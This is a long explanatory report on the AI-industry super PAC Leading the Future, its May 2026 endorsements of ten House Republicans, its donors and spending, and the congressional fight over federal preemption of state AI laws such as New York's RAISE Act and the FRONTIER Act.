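# Leading the Future's Second Slate of House Republican Endorsements, May 2026

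## The ten endorsements and the group that made them

Leading the Future is an American political committee that spends money on elections to shape how Congress regulates artificial intelligence. Nearly all of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two co-founders, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The group wants a single set of federal AI rules that would override at least some state AI laws. On May 22, 2026, it endorsed ten Republican members of the House of Representatives. Breitbart, a conservative news site, published the list as an exclusive. Seven of the members were running for reelection and three for the Senate.

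| Member | State | Main office in May 2026 | Office sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Scalise | Louisiana | House majority leader | House |
| Brett Guthrie | Kentucky | Chair, Energy and Commerce Committee | House |
| Richard Hudson | North Carolina | Chair, National Republican Congressional Committee | House |
| Julie Fedorchak | North Dakota | Representative, at large; member of the Energy and Commerce Committee | House |
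| French Hill | Arkansas | Chair, Financial Services Committee | House |
| Michael Baumgartner | Washington | Representative, 5th District | House |
| Andy Barr | Kentucky | Representative, 6th District | Senate |
| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma | Representative, 1st District | Senate |
| Lance Gooden | Texas | Representative, 5th District | House |
| Julia Letlow | Louisiana | Representative, 5th District | Senate |

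Scalise, Guthrie, Hudson and Hill had influence well beyond their own votes. As majority leader, Scalise scheduled the House's work, and his office's website carries his announcement of the 2026 calendar. Guthrie and Hill each chaired a full committee. Hudson chaired the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the party's campaign arm for House races, which on April 27 had announced eight more candidates for a program meant to protect and expand the Republican majority (NRCC, 2026). He therefore had reason to welcome an outside group with money for Republicans, regardless of what it did in his own district.

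Letlow had a seat on the party's Steering Committee, which hands out committee assignments, according to the House Republican Conference's roster. Hern became chair of the party's Policy Committee at the start of 2025, but the same roster lists Jay Obernolte of California as chair, as does Wikipedia's *House Republican Conference* in its list of leaders as of April 16, 2026.

### What a super PAC's endorsement amounts to

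Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports, calls super PACs "Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees" in its *PAC Table 3a* (2026). An independent expenditure is spending, usually on television advertisements, that urges a candidate's election or defeat, is not coordinated with any candidate, and is reported to the FEC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) dates the growth of such spending from *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate money in elections. The center campaigns to overturn the legal framework that allows this spending.

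An endorsement is only a public statement of support. It doesn't commit the group to spending money or require the candidate's consent. On June 4, 2026, thirteen days after the May announcement, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no independent expenditures by Leading the Future itself. The lead committee raises money and passes it to affiliates, which buy the advertising. Substantial spending followed some endorsements, such as the $1.2 million that the network's Republican affiliate spent supporting Letlow's Senate race. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from FEC records that the network's general-election spending was modest and went mostly to safe seats.

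Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that advocacy organizations wrote to a group of Democrats in April 2026, urging them to reject Leading the Future's backing. The letter cited Americans' worries about rising costs, deepfakes, harm to children and threats to jobs. A candidate can disown an endorsement and publicly ask the super PAC not to advertise, but the super PAC does not have to comply.

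### The network and its strategists

The group went public in August 2025. Its launch release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), announced more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed". It listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group planned to use federal and state super PACs to back friendly candidates and oppose others in primaries and general elections, and nonprofits to develop policy, score legislators and run issue campaigns. Its first four states were New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the group's position would mostly match that of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser.

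Two strategists run Leading the Future, one from Republican politics and one from Democratic politics. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm. The launch release says the firm has worked for over half of the party's current House and Senate leadership and for every major Republican national committee. It names none of those clients, so it does not establish whether Scalise or Hudson was one. Josh Vlasto worked for New York Democrats, first as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and then as chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo.

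Vlasto had also advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Wikipedia's *Leading the Future*. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake. Sledge describes the method as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding allies and possible allies in both parties.

Because the network works with both parties, it spends on Republicans through American Mission and on Democrats through Think Big, so that no Republican has to share a committee with a Democrat. Build American AI is a nonprofit, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its initial job as advertising for the industry's legislative program while the super PAC worked on the midterm races. A state committee, American Mission Florida, received $3 million in early 2026. A fourth federal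 super PAC, Building the Future, backs candidates who favor data centers and did not begin advertising until mid-October 2026.

The network's super PACs had spent $37.6 million across 50 races by December 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks industry money in elections. Half of that supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent was spent opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The network spent nothing against Republicans, so a House Republican who declined to help the group in 2026 had little evidence that it would punish him, even though punishment is half of the Fairshake method.

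### Announced money and reported money

Coverage of the group uses two very different sets of figures for its money, one for the whole network and one for the lead committee. In January 2026, Leading the Future said the network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in hand. By April it was announcing more than $140 million. The lead committee's FEC reports total about $75 million over the same period.

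For 2025, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company on August 22, which the committee attributed half to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12. Perplexity gave $100,000, and bank interest brought the total to $50.3 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March shows one more gift, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on February 11, again attributed half to each founder.

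Outside donors gave the affiliates very little directly. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. With the gifts to the lead committee, the total is about $75.9 million. Citation Needed's figure of $80.8 million double-counts a $5 million transfer from the lead committee to Think Big. Although Leading the Future promised a broad coalition of technology companies and investors in its launch release, the super PACs' filings show that about 99 percent of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans.

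Part of the gap between announcement and filing exists because the announced total covers the nonprofits as well as the super PACs, as NOTUS, a Washington news site, explained in January. A nonprofit such as Build American AI may run "issue ads" that name a candidate. As long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised, and it does not have to disclose its donors.

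Nonprofit money probably does not explain the whole gap. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' combined receipts at $50.8 million and their combined cash at $49.6 million at the end of 2025, so they had spent only about $1.2 million. The network as a whole, by its own figures, had raised $125 million and held $70 million. Either the nonprofits spent some $54 million within a few months of starting up, or the $125 million included pledges that donors had not yet paid. The April figure also suggests that the totals included pledges. The lead committee alone took in $25 million between January and March, yet the announced total rose by only about $15 million, as one would expect if the group had already counted some of Andreessen Horowitz's February payment as a pledge. The announced totals are round numbers preceded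 by "more than", so this is only an inference.

If the totals do include pledges, not all of them were paid. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the group a second $25 million. It is unclear whether the group had ever counted that gift.

Leading the Future sent American Mission and Think Big $5 million each in December 2025 and the same again in February 2026. (It could not also have given Build American AI $5 million in 2025, as NOTUS's account can be read to say, because its filing shows it paid out only $11.0 million that year, including the $10 million to the two super PACs.) Between April and June, the quarter of the May endorsements, each affiliate received another $10 million, and the lead committee finished June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC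 keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The group therefore had ample cash when it endorsed the ten and was already moving money to its Republican arm. But it lacked new income, and it reported no donations from July to September, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in October in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

### The April slate and the May slate

The May list was the group's second slate of House Republicans. On April 16, 2026, the group had endorsed twelve others, including Tom Emmer of Minnesota, the majority whip; Guy Reschenthaler of Pennsylvania, his chief deputy; Obernolte, the Policy Committee chair; Russell Fry of South Carolina; and Brandon Gill and August Pfluger, both of Texas. Obernolte mattered most for legislation because on June 4 he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which would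 override state laws on AI development for three years.

The April slate included the party's vote-counters and the member closest to writing a bill. The May slate added the leader who outranks the whip and two committee chairs. The roster of the House Republican Conference begins with ten leadership posts, from the speaker down, and after May 22 members endorsed by the group held at least five of them. These choices make more sense as a way to build goodwill with members who would decide whether an AI bill advanced than as an effort aimed mainly at tipping close races. On May 8, between the two slates, the group also endorsed three Democrats. All three had said that AI needs regulation, for reasons including privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

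Moffatt spoke for the group on both Republican slates, but his emphasis changed. In April he promised that the endorsed members would deliver "basic safety standards," among other things. In May he talked about jobs, competition with China and protecting children. The difference could matter a lot in a statute. "Basic safety standards" might include duties on the companies that build the most capable models, such as testing them before release. Protecting children is a narrower aim, which Congress could meet with rules for chatbots and social apps without imposing duties on model developers.

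Two press statements are weak evidence of a change in policy, however, and the group's other remarks that spring combine the same themes. When the group released its first-quarter figures in April, Moffatt and Vlasto said they would back candidates committed to a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". In his statement for the three Democrats, Vlasto called for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" and again mentioned jobs near the beginning.

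The larger shift in tone had come earlier. At the launch in August 2025, the two men warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", and in January 2026 they still told lawmakers not to let "demagoguery" distract them. By spring they were talking about safety and families, though they still demanded a single national framework.

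## What a national AI framework that overrides state laws means

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, so if Congress forbids states to regulate some subject, a company can ask a court to set aside any state law that does. Congress may write its own rules to replace the state laws, or it may write none. Preemption may cover all of AI or one small part of it. A voter therefore learns very little from hearing that a member of Congress "supports preemption" without knowing which kind.

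A bare moratorium bars states from enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years and puts nothing in their place. House Republicans proposed one in their 2025 budget bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) writes that it would have replaced state AI laws "with essentially nothing". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that there is "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing" (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Congress can instead override state laws and impose federal duties in the same bill, as the Great American AI Act would have done.

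Federal rules can also set either a minimum, which lawyers call a "floor", or a maximum, called a "ceiling", that states may not exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more, and many do. Lieu pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy floor. The fight over AI is mostly about ceilings, because a floor would leave companies subject to any stricter state laws.

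Finally, a law can regulate how companies develop AI models or how people use them. For example, a law requiring a laboratory to publish its safety tests regulates development, while one forbidding a lender to use a discriminatory scoring system regulates use. Laws on developing the most capable models apply to a handful of companies, but laws on use can apply to almost any business. Some laws are hard to classify. Bullock gives the example of Idaho's law on chatbots and child safety, which places duties on the companies that operate chatbots, though a company might have to train the model differently to comply.

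### What Leading the Future asks for

The August 2025 launch release in Georgia CEO did not mention preemption. The group promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda" at the federal and state levels, and said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, along with the people who support those policies. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same month that the group's two leaders were already complaining that their opponents would "erect a patchwork of regulation". "Patchwork" is the usual word for the problem that preemption is supposed to solve.

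By the fall the network was explicitly demanding a national framework. Axios described the agenda of its nonprofit, Build American AI, as federal regulation in place of state regulation. Newsio (2025) reported that the network began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy in November 2025. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit, posted a photograph of himself at the White House, where he said he was discussing "the need for a national AI framework". On the same day President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". In July 2026 Vlasto told CNBC that the network wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI".

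"Consistent" suggests a federal ceiling, since a floor would still let state laws differ. The statements leave most of the design open, including which duties companies would owe, whether states would keep their laws on using AI, and when the override would end. The group's wording is compatible with both a strict federal safety law and one that requires very little.

### The RAISE Act as a test

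New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a better guide because the group had to respond to an actual text. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning about them, according to CIO Dive. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bores sponsored it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes.

The legislature had passed a tougher version in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated and signed in December dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) explains that industry lobbyists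 had pushed for a text closer to SB 53, California's law on the same subject, arguing that companies need uniform state rules. The sponsors won back some stronger language on reporting critical incidents.

Vlasto cites Leading the Future's support for the final law as proof that the group does not oppose state laws in principle. The network also spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC. The spending is better evidence of the group's priorities than the support, because the group gave up nothing by endorsing a law that the governor had already softened.

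Still, the group's support for RAISE is hard to reconcile with its opponents' account of its aims. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, called preemption the "sole mission" of Leading the Future and similar super PACs, and described it as a ban on state laws that protect children and workers. A group that wanted no state AI laws would have had little reason to back RAISE in any form. The RAISE episode suggests that the group can accept duties to publish safety plans and report incidents if they are light and roughly the same everywhere, but that it will spend heavily to discourage a state from going further. This is only one case in one state, and it doesn't show what the group would accept from Congress.

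### The proposals, from May 2025 to December 2026

Four attempts to limit state AI laws matter most for judging the ten members. Only the first three came before the May 22 endorsements. A fifth attempt, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the fourth.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | Federal duties on AI companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI or automated decisions | Ten years | None | Dead; the Senate struck it |
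| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers too burdensome | No end date | None | Cannot override state law by itself |
| White House framework, March 20, 2026 | Laws on AI development, and some others | None given | Mainly child protection | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 4, 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Sponsors reworked its safety parts |
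| FRONTIER Act, July 23, 2026 | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk | No end date in its preemption section | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Not enacted |

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29 to 24 to approve a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, after Democrats tried to remove it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It made exceptions for state laws that eased AI deployment and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

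The ban was still very broad. Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, told IAPP that it would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI law and the part of its privacy law that lets consumers opt out of automated processing. He thought the state might still have pursued some of the same conduct as an unfair and deceptive business practice.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real budgetary purpose out of such bills, so the committee attached the ban to a $500 million federal investment in AI, which Guthrie said state laws could jeopardize. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the ban still violated the rule.

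The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the provision. Alliance for the Future, which favors preemption, called the removal "a serious loss for American innovation" in its statement *After Reconciliation*.

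The lopsided vote makes the Senate look more hostile to preemption than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision after his deal collapsed. By March 2026, Blackburn had her own draft, which she presented as "one federal rulebook for AI". Biometric Update reported that she wanted to write Trump's executive order into law, with protections for children, creators and others. She had objected to overriding state laws without putting protections in their place, not to preemption itself.

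After House leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with laws the administration found onerous. He also asked advisers to write a legislative proposal for preemption that would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and on the states' own purchases of AI.

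The order had produced mixed results by June 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates and advocates for free enterprise, counts Colorado as the task force's first win. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's AI law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado has since replaced the law with a lighter one. Because the state yielded so quickly, the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a state fought back. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a policy statement on AI.

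On March 20, 2026, the White House published the AI framework that Trump had asked for, a short list of recommendations with no bill text. It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked for new protections for children, but advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. House Republican leaders welcomed the framework. House Democrats responded the same day with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to "ensure states can enact commonsense safeguards", as Biometric Update reported.

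This was the most recent significant proposal when Leading the Future endorsed the ten House Republicans. A member who spoke about "a national framework" in May 2026 most likely meant this proposal, which would override state laws, set child-safety rules, and place few duties on the companies building the most capable models.

**The Great American AI Act.** The Obernolte-Trahan draft went much further on federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Outside auditors would have checked whether the companies' safety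 measures were adequate. Bullock writes that Trahan had agreed to preemption after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed many people in Washington.

In return, the three-year override would have covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but exempted general laws and "post-deployment activities". The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data would be overridden too. It stressed that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standard, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

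Nobody could say exactly which state laws the draft would have overridden, because Congress had never used the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause. Bullock expects that courts would have looked at what a state law does, whatever the state called it. He points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court decided that the sales ban in effect regulated them. On that reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Child-safety laws like Idaho's might or might not have survived. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but judged that its preemption would make it harmful on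 balance.

**The FRONTIER Act.** The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the safety parts of the draft and introduced the bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, submitting to outside audits of that work, and reporting safety incidents. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

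This addresses most of Bullock's complaint about scope, but the three-year limit is gone. (In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still gave the bill's term as three years, which was the term in the June draft.) The word "new" is also unclear. It could spare duties that states have already imposed, but the sponsors said they wanted a uniform national standard, which would be hard to achieve with three state laws still in force.

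The narrowing won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, backed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the improvement but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

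As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no law preempting state AI laws. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to Guthrie's committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The bill was one of dozens on AI in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

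In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. They were discussing one that would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). By mid-September they had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

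Republican leaders disagreed about whether to legislate at all. In the same week, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate". Those remarks matter for Leading the Future because a party that sees no need for federal safety rules has little to offer Democrats in exchange for votes to override state laws, and bills other than budget bills generally need 60 votes to pass the Senate.

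### The arguments over preemption

Supporters usually begin by objecting to conflicting state rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, has shared this worry. He signed his state's AI law in 2024 and a year later supported the federal moratorium, to give Congress time to find a national solution.

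State laws on the most advanced models, however, differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Bullock finds the transparency rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially identical", although Illinois also requires audits. Companies' complaint about a patchwork is stronger for automated decisions, training data and chatbots, where state laws differ more. The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the widest support among safety advocates, would leave much of that variation in place, so it does the least to address the complaint.

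A related argument is that small firms cannot afford lawyers in every state. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, complained in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that New York had added to a patchwork "for small developers to navigate". RAISE is a poor example because its duties fall on "the largest AI developers", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and the network itself thanked Hochul for amendments that took account of small companies. California's training-data law would have been a better example, since it has no exemption for small firms. A federal law could also deal with this problem by exempting only small companies from certain state rules, which would need far less preemption than the industry has sought.

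Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two scholars who favor preemption, argued in 2025 that the growing number of state bills could make the United States lose its lead over China at a critical moment. The argument depends on state laws slowing American laboratories, and there is little sign of that so far. California's safety law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic, a California company, announced Mythos in April. But that shows only that one light law did not stop one company, and supporters of preemption mostly worry about stricter laws that states have yet to pass.

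Opponents reply that the public may most need those future laws, and that people would also lose protections now. In a 2025 letter, state lawmakers from seven states and the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that the moratorium would keep states from acting even if AI caused measurable harm, such as discriminatory lending or invasive surveillance at work. Supporters answer that general laws against fraud and discrimination would survive, as they would have under every bill described here. That answer is fair for harms those laws cover, but weaker for duties to disclose, test or report, which exist only because a legislature wrote them for AI.

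The other objection is that Congress would not adequately replace the state laws. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator who signed the letter, noted that Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock offers the best reply, although he opposes broad preemption. Federal agencies can write detailed rules and license auditors on a scale that Illinois cannot match. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards leniency. He adds that xAI complied with California's law by publishing a bare and very general safety plan. A federal regulator with power to set minimum standards could demand more.

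This is a good argument for federal rules but a much less complete one for preemption, because Congress could create the federal system and leave state laws in place. Preemption is in these bills mainly because Republicans and the industry want it, and Democrats who want federal duties may need to accept it in exchange. How good the trade is depends on how much each side gives. Replacing three state safety laws with a stronger federal version is easy to defend. Giving up all state laws on AI development, including future ones, would require states to trust Congress to keep its rules up to date.

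Public First Action, Leading the Future's main opponent in the midterms, also accepts in principle that federal law can replace state law. Its head, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach".

But Carson sets a high bar. He is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and in that role he called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. The draft had audits, safety plans and daily fines, and he still thought the price too high. (His group has a wealthy backer of its own. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, which a spokesman said it may use only for public education about AI policy.)

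### How to weigh a member's record

Members of Congress leave many kinds of evidence about preemption, and some of it is nearly worthless. The following scale runs from the strongest to the weakest:

1. The member wrote a preemption bill, as Michael Baumgartner had.
2. The member used an office to advance one, for example by putting it before a committee or trying to attach it to a bill that Congress had to pass.
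3. The member spoke or wrote in favor of preemption.
4. The member only voted for a larger package that contained it.
5. No record found.

The scale ranks acts by how much they require of a politician and how clearly they concern preemption. An author has to choose a text and defend its exceptions. A chair who advances a provision uses time and goodwill that could have gone to something else. A speech requires little, and a politician can praise "one national standard" without accepting any particular version. The scale measures how firmly a record ties someone to preemption, not how much state law that person would override. A member with no record may support preemption, oppose it, or never have thought about it.

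All ten members voted for the 2025 budget bill on May 22, 2025, when it still contained the moratorium. Saying that they "voted to ban state AI laws" would be misleading, because the bill was mainly about taxes, health coverage and border spending, and the House never held a separate floor vote on the moratorium. The vote also cannot help explain why Leading the Future picked these ten, since only two Republicans voted no. Some members may not even have known about the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill, then said she had been unaware of the moratorium and would have opposed it.

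The House voted again on July 3, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, so a vote for the final bill is no evidence of a member's position on preemption. The 29-24 vote in the Energy and Commerce Committee is somewhat better evidence than either floor vote, because Democrats had just tried to remove the moratorium and the members present knew they were keeping it.

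## The majority leader and the Energy and Commerce Committee: Scalise, Guthrie, Hudson and Fedorchak

Four members of the May slate held positions that would normally give them a role in moving a preemption bill through the House. Guthrie, Hudson and Fedorchak sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where most of the serious AI bills begin, and Scalise scheduled floor votes as majority leader. Guthrie and Scalise had already used their positions to try to override state AI laws, while Hudson and Fedorchak had much less of a record on the issue.

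### How a bill moves through the House

After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its contents, nearly always on the parliamentarian's advice. According to LegiScan, the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee, each to consider only the provisions within its own jurisdiction. The committee named first, in this case Energy and Commerce, has the main responsibility. The Speaker may give the other a deadline so that it can't hold up the bill indefinitely.

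The chair of the main committee can then send the bill to a subcommittee, which hears witnesses and may amend the text. At the markup, members of the full committee propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to send the bill to the House. The chair chooses which bills to mark up and when, and most bills die because a chair never schedules them. A majority of the House, 218 members, can pull a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but this seldom works because some members of the majority party have to defy their own leaders.

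A major bill next goes to the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee writes a resolution that limits debate and lists the amendments members may offer. This list can determine whether a preemption clause stays in the bill, because a member who objects only to that clause needs permission to propose deleting it. The committee gave no such permission in May 2025, so the House voted on the moratorium only as part of the whole budget bill.

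The House has to adopt the Rules Committee's resolution before it can debate the bill, and when the majority is narrow, a few of its members can defeat the resolution by voting no. Leaders can avoid this by bringing up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. A preemption bill could pass that way only if a large number of Democrats voted for it.

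| Step | Who decides | Power of the four members | Limit of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The Speaker | None | Does not apply |
| Subcommittee | The subcommittee's chair, if the full committee's chair uses one | Hudson, on communications bills | Cannot make the full committee act |
| Markup | The committee, on its chair's schedule | Guthrie sets the agenda; he, Hudson and Fedorchak each have one vote | Cannot get a bill to the floor |
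| Rules Committee | The majority's leaders, in effect | Scalise, informally | Cannot make the House adopt the terms of debate |
| Floor | The majority leader schedules; the House votes | Scalise | Cannot supply the votes or bind the Senate |

Leaders can also attach a provision to a bill that is already moving and that Congress has to pass. Republicans tried this twice in 2025, with the budget bill and then with the annual defense bill. The first attempt went through a markup in Guthrie's committee, but the second would have bypassed it.

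### The jurisdiction of Energy and Commerce

House rules give each committee a list of subjects, and none of the lists includes AI. Energy and Commerce handles it through older subjects such as interstate commerce, consumer protection, communications and energy. The committee's website claims "the broadest jurisdiction of any congressional authorizing committee", meaning a committee that writes programs and rules rather than annual spending bills. Even its environment subcommittee, one of six, has dealt with AI. In September 2026 it examined a draft bill on drinking water systems and the demands that data centers place on them.

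The committee's broad jurisdiction helps explain why the group would want Guthrie's goodwill. A bill that sets disclosure requirements for AI developers, limits what states may regulate, and makes it easier to power data centers could fall mostly within that jurisdiction, so he would not have to bargain over it with many other chairs.

He would have to bargain with some committee chairs. The Science Committee covers research and technical standards, and the Great American AI Act draft would have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The Judiciary Committee handles the courts and copyright, so it has a claim on provisions about who can sue an AI company. A chair who feels bypassed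 can object to the Speaker or ask for a say in the text, and either can take months.

### Guthrie and the 2025 moratorium

Guthrie became chairman in January 2025 and soon made AI one of the committee's main subjects. That April he held a hearing with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing on AI*, he credits Schmidt's book with giving him "a sense of mission" as chairman and summarizes its message as "the US versus China". He said people in the industry had told him they had the talent and the capital but lacked energy and "the correct regulatory framework", and he pointed to Europe as the example to avoid. Leading the Future made much the same case when it launched four months later, so it did not have to persuade him.

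A month after the hearing, his committee put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its part of the budget bill. Obernolte, who sits on the committee, later called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that its supporters never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). "I was flabbergasted when it got off the floor of the House," he added. He said the supporters wanted to start a discussion about which parts of AI policy belong to the states and which to Congress.

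Obernolte had good reason to play down the moratorium in February 2026, because the Senate had rejected it 99 to 1 and he was preparing a bill that needed Democratic votes. It is also odd to be shocked that a committee approved a provision its chairman had put in its bill. But Guthrie's remarks at the time support part of Obernolte's account. On June 11, 2025, weeks before the Senate vote, Guthrie predicted that the moratorium would "probably not be the full 10 years" (Mueller, 2025, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill’s 10-year AI regulatory ban*). The ten years look more like an opening negotiating position than a settled view of how long states should stay out of AI regulation.

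Two weeks later, Guthrie said the moratorium had to last only until his committee had written a federal standard, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium*. He promised leaders of states that already had AI laws that "we're not going to substitute something with nothing."

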